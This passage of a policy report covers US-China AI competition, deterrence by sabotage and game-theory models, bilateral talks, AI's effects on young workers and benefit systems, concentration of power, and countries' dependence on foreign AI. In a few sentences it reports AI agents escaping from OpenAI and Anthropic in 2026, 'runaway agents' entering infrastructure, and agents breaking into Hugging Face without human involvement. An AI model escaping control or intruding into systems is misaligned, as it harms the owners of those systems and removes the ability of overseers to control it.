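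One danger of a race is that competitors cut corners. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that companies already skimp on safety and security to keep up with one another, and that this will do more damage as models improve. The escapes of agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are consistent with his warning but don't prove it, because a company with no competitors might have made the same mistakes.

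Misperception is another danger, because each country must guess most of what the other is doing, and an accident could look like an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if runaway agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

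A country that expects to lose the race might also attack while it still can. It could bomb data centres or use methods that are harder to trace, such as cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. Mueller points out in the same collection that the difficulty of tracing an attack weakens any threat to retaliate, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Nobody has a record of such attacks to study, so RAND built a game called Breakwater to explore when rivals might resort to them. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game.

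Frelinger and Mueller take the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that would leave them unable to respond. By the late 1960s, enough of each side's weapons could survive a first strike that leaders could wait and check before acting. Frelinger and Mueller want to give leaders similar confidence about AI by making the American AI industry hard to disable and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

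The strategy does little to prevent an accident in an American laboratory. It also depends on having time to adapt. If a rival's breakthrough produced a weapon that no existing defence could withstand, resilience would not help much.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger of misperception makes the period before advanced AI arrives the riskiest, because nobody knows what rivals can do. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a slow one. Her argument is a useful warning that a pause may prolong the uncertainty. But it depends on transparency, and countries that think they are competing for a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress.

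James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection, doubts that the advantage would be decisive. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan that nobody could realistically test. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the race could become much poorer and less influential, but it would still be too dangerous to invade. This weakens both the case for racing and the motive for a preventive attack, provided that leaders believe it.

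### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If neither country trusts the other to stop, each could threaten to stop the other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built their *Superintelligence Strategy* around this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

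Under MAIM, states deter one another from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. Suppose the United States is close to building a system far more capable than people. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system, and would face an overwhelmingly powerful rival if it didn't. China therefore has a reason to disable the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical damage to data centres. American leaders can foresee this, so they don't make the attempt. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive.

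The attraction of MAIM is that it needs no treaty and very little trust. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, set out the main case against it, which Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later restated:

- The threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
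- Neither country is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which it should attack.
- A country that finishes before its rival strikes could then block the attack, so the threat may encourage it to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

Mazarr adds that MAIM's comparison to nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

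Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics. The original proposal already contains a partial answer to doubts about credibility, since a saboteur can corrupt a training run without bombing hundreds of sites. But covert sabotage is a weak deterrent, because the victim may mistake it for a software fault or restart training from a saved copy a few weeks later.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives arguments on both sides of whether a rival would have time to act. If the most dangerous stage of progress takes months or years, China would probably notice and be able to respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch it unprepared, though that would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. The harder problem is that there is no threshold for attacking, so a government can notice a rival's progress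 every month and still not know when an attack is justified.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that promises alone won't create enough trust, so the United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attacks and accidents. His plan assumes that advanced AI will arrive in many uneven steps, so no country gains a sudden advantage in everything. If it arrives in one jump instead, the two countries will find it hardest to keep their promise at the most important time.

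Even a government that rejects MAIM as a policy may have to prepare for sabotage, because a frightened rival might target a training run whether or not anyone had adopted the doctrine. Better protection would help either way.

### Why rivals may choose sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to ask what the United States and China would do if each pursued its own interests. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play only once. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure. Each cell lists the American payoff first, then the Chinese payoff.

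| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is therefore the better choice whatever China does, and China faces the same incentives. Both countries end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual sabotage is an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

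Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. A wonder weapon raises the prize for betraying a cooperative rival, for example from 4 to 10.

The result for repeated play is more surprising, since repetition often helps people cooperate. A player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. But the threat only works if there is likely to be a tomorrow, and the arrival of advanced AI could end the game. Suppose each country would answer a betrayal with sabotage in every later round. In the standard theory of repeated games, cooperation can then last only if the chance of another round is at least

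(T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff for betraying a cooperative rival, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both choose sabotage. In the table this is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half. With the wonder weapon it is (10 − 3) / (10 − 2), or seven eighths. If each round lasts a year, cooperation would break down once the chance of advanced AI arriving within the year rose above one in eight. This calculation is one way repetition could fail to help, and Root's own model may differ in its details.

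The possibility of a preemptive strike gives countries a reason to attack out of fear as well as greed. If the first attack could leave the victim unable to retaliate, even a country that would prefer peace has to worry about waiting too long.

The final version of Root's model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues the wrong goals. These could make cooperation possible. To see how, suppose that sabotage by either country leads to a reckless race that costs both of them 3 units. The first table becomes:

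| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| **US sabotages** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If China cooperates, the United States now does better by cooperating too, but if China chooses sabotage, the United States still loses less by doing the same. There are two equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, the United States should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will. If the shared loss were 10 units, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

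*Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order, partly on the grounds that a race is dangerous even for the winner. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also objects that most public discussion accepts the first table without question.

The second table shows how a race could continue even when both countries expect it to harm them. In the bottom right cell, each gets −1, but a country that stopped alone would get −2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation, in which states race towards a shared disaster because leading is still better than following. On this account, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

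None of these models shows which table the world resembles. That depends on how large the shared danger is, which leaders may judge differently. A president who trusts American laboratories and distrusts Chinese ones may think the United States can race with little risk, and so believe the world is closer to the first table.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

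The commitment covers the easiest step. Having evaluators present doesn't slow a company down, though they could give competitors and governments evidence that it was keeping a promise to slow down. An agreement on pace would be harder. It might conflict with competition law, and it wouldn't restrain a company that stayed out.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Opponents of a slowdown can also argue that American companies could lose the first-mover advantage, since an agreement among them to slow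 down would not bind Chinese companies.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed on a few limits. In November 2024 their leaders said that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

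Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the nuclear agreement but vaguer, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice would still count as involved in each decision.

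A working incident channel could help with the accident LaRoche worries about. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu said the real questions were what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times. Australia's experience with an unread email shows how much the second question matters. Such a channel wouldn't slow the race, however, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

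The relationship behind the talks is also fragile. The US Commerce Department issued its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but an incident channel needs to keep working when they are no longer in charge. The two were expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

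### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead lasts. China's best models trail America's by an estimated six to nine months, and the chip controls may explain part of that gap. This suggests that rivals have been able to copy most breakthroughs fairly quickly. If so, an all-out race would bring only a short lead at a high risk. But *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes the opposing view, that catching up will become slower and more expensive. Past gaps are weak evidence against this view, because they come mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research. Governments can watch whether the gap grows as American companies automate more of their research. If it does, the case for staying ahead becomes much stronger.

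People also disagree about whether countries could check that a rival was holding back. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is unusually difficult to verify because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks. Monitoring chips might also help, if governments start before too many chips are untracked.

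RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models a rivalry in which each country first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret. A country that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they have stopped. Inspections, incident reports and registers of computing power are therefore useful in diplomacy as well as at home.

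In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a country that only wants to reach advanced AI first will cheat unless its rival can detect it. Detection deters less as advanced AI gets closer, because less time remains to punish the cheat. RAND recommends agreeing early on rewards or penalties that would apply after advanced AI arrives. For example, countries could promise to share the benefits of AI only with those that had kept the deal.

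Finally, a race needs at least two countries that believe there is something to win. According to CNAS (2026), advanced AI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so. Mazarr similarly reads most reports as showing that Chinese experts expect gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If so, China has less reason to attack an American project than MAIM assumes, and some of the pressure to race may come from the United States itself.

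This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders are inferring the views of a secretive government, and those views could change quickly. If Chinese leaders came to believe in a first-mover advantage, they might favour more aggressive action, as players did in Smith and colleagues' Two Moonshots exercises. American officials could help spread that belief by saying that the winner will dominate the world. The United States can invest heavily in staying ahead without making that claim.

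## What if preparation neglects workers, public consent and checks on power?

The United States could stay ahead of China, avoid a war and still leave many Americans worse off. Even if AI models work as intended, people can lose their jobs faster than the government can help them. Voters who were never consulted about AI can turn against it, and the few people who control the best systems can gain power that nobody else can check.

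### A shock faster than the safety net

Most government help for people who lose their jobs works slowly. American unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages for up to 26 weeks. Training programmes have to find teachers and places, and guess which jobs will still exist when the course ends. AI could strain both because it can affect many employers at once. A model that can process claims for one insurer can do it for every insurer in the country within months.

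A backlog of unemployed workers could form quickly. Suppose AI displaces 200,000 workers a month and only 50,000 a month find new jobs. After six months, 900,000 people are still out of work, and the first of them have used up their 26 weeks of unemployment benefits.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that nothing like that has happened yet.

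Unemployment insurance may also not cover the people AI affects first. Eligibility depends on past wages and on having lost a job involuntarily, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually receives nothing. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 haven't risen along with unemployment. One reason could be that first-time job seekers don't qualify, though complicated applications and strict state rules also keep people from claiming.

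### What has happened to young workers so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already hurting young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

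The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing ones, which is the kind of harm unemployment insurance handles worst.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP data.

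Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, so they may prefer to hire experienced workers.

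Lambert and Schindler compared how AI and remote work relate to junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

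This seriously challenges studies that look only at AI exposure, but it doesn't settle the matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after controlling for remote work, using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. The gap also kept widening in 2026, years after the pandemic sent people home, although firms may be slow to change how they hire. The studies also measure different things, since the number of young people in a job can fall even if their share of new hires doesn't. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment, and their data end in 2025.

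Data on graduate unemployment are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had finished their education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and unemployment is always higher.

The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3 percent, according to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. Summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI*. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This added almost two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

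Both findings could be true. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while junior programming jobs disappear. A household survey also includes fairly few people from this narrow group, so it could miss a modest change.

A study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs found that the firms that invested most in AI increased entry-level employment by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But successful firms may have more money for both AI and staff, and they may be taking business from competitors that are cutting jobs.

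Managers' plans suggest that their willingness to use AI instead of hiring beginners depends on the kind of work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity for a long time. Some read about standardised tasks and others about tasks that required judgment. Those who read about judgment tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, but significantly more for beginners. These are intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a real budget.

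Together, the studies show that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but that young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations, probably partly because of AI. A lasting fall in junior hiring would do the most harm later, because people usually learn judgment by starting with simple tasks. Firms that give those tasks to AI may run short of experienced workers in ten years, and benefit programmes cannot replace the missing experience.

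### Benefits, wage insurance and better data

The cause of the decline affects which remedy makes sense. If remote work is mainly responsible, firms could do a lot by bringing beginners into the office more often and training their managers. If AI is responsible, workers may need much more help from the government. The proposals for that help differ in what they assume about the shock:

| Policy | What it would do | Main weakness |
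|---|---|---|
| Automatic benefit triggers | Extend benefits once unemployment reaches a set rate | Can miss a shock confined to a few occupations |
| Wage insurance | Pay part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job | Does nothing for people who can't find any job |
| Retraining | Prepare workers for different jobs | AI may soon do those jobs too |
| Employer reports | Show where AI is changing employment | Employers may not know, or admit, what AI caused |

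An automatic trigger lets Congress debate the policy before an emergency. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double the maximum length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. The trigger also works without proof that AI caused the job losses.

The national unemployment rate can rise only slightly even when one group loses many jobs. If a group makes up 5 percent of the labour force and its unemployment rate jumps from 7 to 27 percent, the national rate rises by only one point. A trigger could instead respond to rapid increases in unemployment within a state or occupation, but officials would need better and faster data to run it.

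Longer benefits are also of little use if the system can't deliver them. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the worker advocacy group NELP, argues that Congress made this mistake during the pandemic by adding a patchwork of new programmes to unemployment insurance without fixing the underlying system. NELP wants comprehensive reform before the next downturn. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a guaranteed national minimum benefit because payments now vary dramatically between states.

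Third Way also wants federal wage insurance for older workers, who may never earn as much as before, even after retraining. Suppose someone who earned $80,000 can now find only a $50,000 job. Insurance that covered half the difference would pay $15,000 a year. The payments encourage people to take a new job quickly, but they could also subsidise employers who offer low wages.

Officials also know too little about how AI is affecting workers. According to Equitable Growth, federal surveys often ask employers only whether they use AI, and nobody links the answers to what happens to those employers' workers. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that a research hub at the Labor Department collect better data and analyse it frequently.

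New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make public companies and firms with more than 50 employees report each year how AI had affected their hiring, layoffs and hours. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in July. The maximum penalty for not reporting would be $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large company could easily afford. A company might also blame AI for layoffs it wanted to make anyway, since modernising sounds better to investors than having hired too many people.

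A government can also overreact. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that fear of job losses could lead Congress to misallocate resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. Better data and a working payment system carry little risk of misallocating resources, because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need them too. A tax on AI use is riskier. One House bill would tax AI companies on the amount of text their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment, and use the money to create jobs. The tax would raise funds when workers most need them, but it could discourage firms from using AI that makes their remaining workers more productive.

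All these measures except the tax depend on most displaced workers eventually finding another job. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI becomes a "general substitute for human labor". In that case, the economy could grow very quickly while wages stopped being a reliable way to share the gains. Extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would then give workers who couldn't find another job only six more months of support.

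### When people feel that nobody asked them

Nearly 80 percent of Americans think it is extremely or very important to protect workers as AI spreads, according to an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll reported by CBS News. Congress has done little to protect them. Even a bipartisan bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs has stalled, according to *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Most Republicans have followed Trump's hands-off approach.

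The poll is weak evidence that voters will revolt. People readily call a goal important when the question doesn't mention the trade-offs, and many who worry about AI vote on other issues. But a large majority with no obvious way to get what it wants is a risk for any government that needs public support for years.

When governments ignore people's grievances, abrupt policy can follow because people use whatever power they have. A voter can't stop a company from releasing a model or make her employer keep hiring, but she can object to a data centre that would use land, water and electricity near her home. Local politicians can respond quickly, since they often control permits and don't need Congress to act. An objection to one data centre can become a campaign against all data centres, and a politician who ignored the earlier complaints has little credibility when offering a compromise.

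Data-centre restrictions, such as the pause in Texas in August 2026, are a poor way to deal with most worries about AI. They reduce computing capacity for hospitals and universities as well as for AI companies, and a company can often build in another state. They also don't help graduates find jobs. Australia's proposed halt on new AI data centres would have the same drawbacks nationwide.

Restrictions can still be reasonable. If a data centre would raise electricity bills or drain a local water supply, residents have good reason to oppose it whatever they think of AI. A temporary pause can give officials time to write proper rules. The pause becomes a policy failure when it lasts because nobody has dealt with the complaint behind it.

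Governments could respond earlier and more precisely, for example by making data centres pay for the grid connections they need, publishing how much water and power each would use, and letting residents negotiate benefits before a site is approved. Britain's plan to judge strategic data centres partly by their contribution to local communities takes a similar approach. But consultation could let a small group of neighbours block a project that would help many people elsewhere. It also can't replace help for displaced workers, who may live far from any data centre.

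The most serious backlash would be violent. Jackson warns that large-scale job displacement could provoke unrest like that of some earlier technological revolutions, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. A government that waited for violence before acting would probably have to choose between repression and a hasty concession.

### Power without other people's cooperation

Leaders who want to abuse their power currently need many people to cooperate. A president who ignored an election result would need soldiers to obey, officials to process the orders and technicians to keep the systems running. Any of them could refuse, resign, work slowly or tell a journalist. The head of a company depends on staff in a similar way.

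Advanced AI could weaken a check on power by doing the work of people who might refuse unlawful orders or expose them. Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. Real people don't decide independently, since a soldier is more likely to refuse if others do. But replacing most of them would still remove many chances for resistance to begin.

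An AI model could help someone seize power even when it works as intended, because a model that follows its owner's instructions perfectly is more useful for this than one that often disobeys. An obedient model could also be dangerous in a company if a few executives could use it to influence officials, hide information from the board or break into a competitor's computers without most employees knowing.

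No one has yet taken over a country this way, and there are good reasons to doubt it would be easy. AI agents broke into Hugging Face without human involvement, but governing a country also requires the public, courts and soldiers to comply. Rival companies and agencies would have AI too. The risk would grow mainly as governments gave AI systems control of weapons, surveillance and essential administration.

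A government could increase the risk while trying to make the country safer. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act might let a president take over so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether this would work in practice. If it did, one small group could control the only leading system.

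Secrecy would make such a project harder to steal from, but also harder to supervise. Most members of Congress, judges and journalists wouldn't know what the system could do or what its managers were asking it to do. Emergency powers could add to the problem if they let officials shut down other people's AI systems while keeping their own.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but proposes checks for one:

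- a board of technical experts that Congress authorises to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model
- a channel for staff to dispute a decision, with a representative to keep them anonymous
- stronger protection for whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
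- prepared responses to several crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power

Urgent warnings also need to arrive quickly. The paper's model is a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it had cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These checks work better against accidents than against abuse by the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch and two internal teams. If the president or the project's leaders were the danger, the warning would go first to people who might depend on them. A stronger design would give some members of Congress and a court direct access to the records, and let each party in Congress choose part of the board. The project would also train models to refuse clearly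 unlawful orders from anyone, including its own head, and let outsiders test whether the models refuse.

Many people would prefer to spread control among several companies, agencies and countries rather than have a single project. The standard reply is that more owners means more chances for misuse. If each owner has a 1 percent chance a year of using a system to cause a disaster, 20 independent owners pose a combined annual risk of about 18 percent. Each owner also has staff a thief could bribe and servers a foreign government could attack.

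But the disasters may not be equally bad. With 20 owners, the other 19 might detect an attack by one of them and defend against it, whereas nobody may be able to resist a single owner who uses the only leading system to take power. Dispersed control is therefore safer when defence is fairly easy, but more dangerous when one release of a biological weapon could kill millions. A government might reduce both risks by limiting how many organisations hold the most dangerous models and dividing authority inside each one. Those few organisations would still have great power, so outside courts and auditors would have to remain strong enough to stop them.

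### Is resilience a useful goal?

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends that the central goal of AI policy be resilience, which it defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It criticises governments for doing nothing about social media and for now waiting to see what AI does, because neither approach made society stronger. Jackson adds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

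Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows which shock is coming. A benefit system that can pay three times the usual number of claims helps after a recession, a pandemic or a wave of automation. Local governments, companies and households can also build resilience, even though they can't control how a laboratory trains its models.

One objection to resilience as a goal is that it is too broad to set priorities. Almost any programme makes something more resilient, whether it pays for a stronger grid, better schools, more cybersecurity staff or mental-health care, so the goal gives an official with $1 billion little help in deciding which to fund. Resilience can also help the wrong people. A government that uses AI to survive mass protests has become more resilient, and so has a company that can carry on after its staff resign over an unlawful order.

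Officials can make the goal more useful by naming the shock, the people they want to protect and how quickly those people should recover. For unemployment, they could measure how many weeks a dismissed worker waits for a first benefit payment when claims suddenly triple. For abuse of power, they could run an exercise to see whether a court order still stops a government AI system when the person in charge wants to keep it running. These tests show where the country is weakest, but officials still have to decide whether a month without income for a million people is worse than a small chance of losing an independent court.

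## How do the risks differ for countries that depend on foreign AI?

A government can audit or tax an AI company on its own territory, or order it to stop a training run. But most countries have no frontier AI developer and no factory that makes advanced chips. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski cites figures that give countries other than the United States and China only about 10 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

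Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats some dependence on the United States and China as unavoidable. It is written for "middle powers", which it defines as countries that can't compete with those two in AI but still hope to influence it.

A supplier or its government can cut off access for countries that depend on foreign AI, and these countries may have little to offer in return for better terms. AI systems they don't control can harm them. They can also spend heavily on domestic models that never catch up.

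### When access disappears

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to organisations it had chosen. It first gave access to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations that it didn't name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Of eight European cybersecurity agencies that Politico spoke to, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it couldn't test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. Most European governments therefore couldn't judge for themselves how urgently they needed to protect their networks.

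On 12 June, as access was widening, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from Mythos 5 and its public version with extra safeguards, Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Standard's *Mythos and the fight over America's most powerful AI* explains that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't easily check its users' nationality.

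Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Whoever was right, foreign customers had no say in the matter.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later but reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Australian security agencies had received a preview of Mythos two weeks before the ban, but they regained access only to Fable.

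The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had its invitation to use Mythos withdrawn in June, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. It received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain had been better placed in April than almost any other foreign government, but its AISI reportedly didn't get 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

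ENISA did find a second supplier. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company has given its cyber models to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used them to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and developers have published fixes for all four. OpenAI is advertising its product, but outsiders can check the fixes.

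A second supplier protects Europe if Anthropic changes its mind, but it gives much less protection against restrictions by the US government, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

### Little to bargain with

Price rises are the mildest risk of importing AI, and buyers can limit them by making it easy to switch suppliers. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht worries more that a supplier short of computing power could slow its service to foreign customers and use the chips at home. A country can't prepare for that by stockpiling, because AI capability has to be produced when it is used. The most serious risk is a complete cutoff.

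Leicht proposes that governments negotiate long-term agreements with several developers, covering both public services and private firms. Such agreements would help with prices and perhaps with slow service, but they would do little about an order like the one in June. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that European business leaders now see commercial contracts as weak protection against American national-security directives.

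The US licence requirement of November 2026 for AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil shows how little say a third country may have. US concern that chips will be diverted has some basis. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment that accuses smugglers of using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies.

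The rule also affects who owns computing capacity in the five countries. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that its exemption for American companies covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A Malaysian-owned data centre has to apply for a licence that an American-owned one in Malaysia doesn't need. Malaysians can still use AI, but they are more likely to rent it from an American company.

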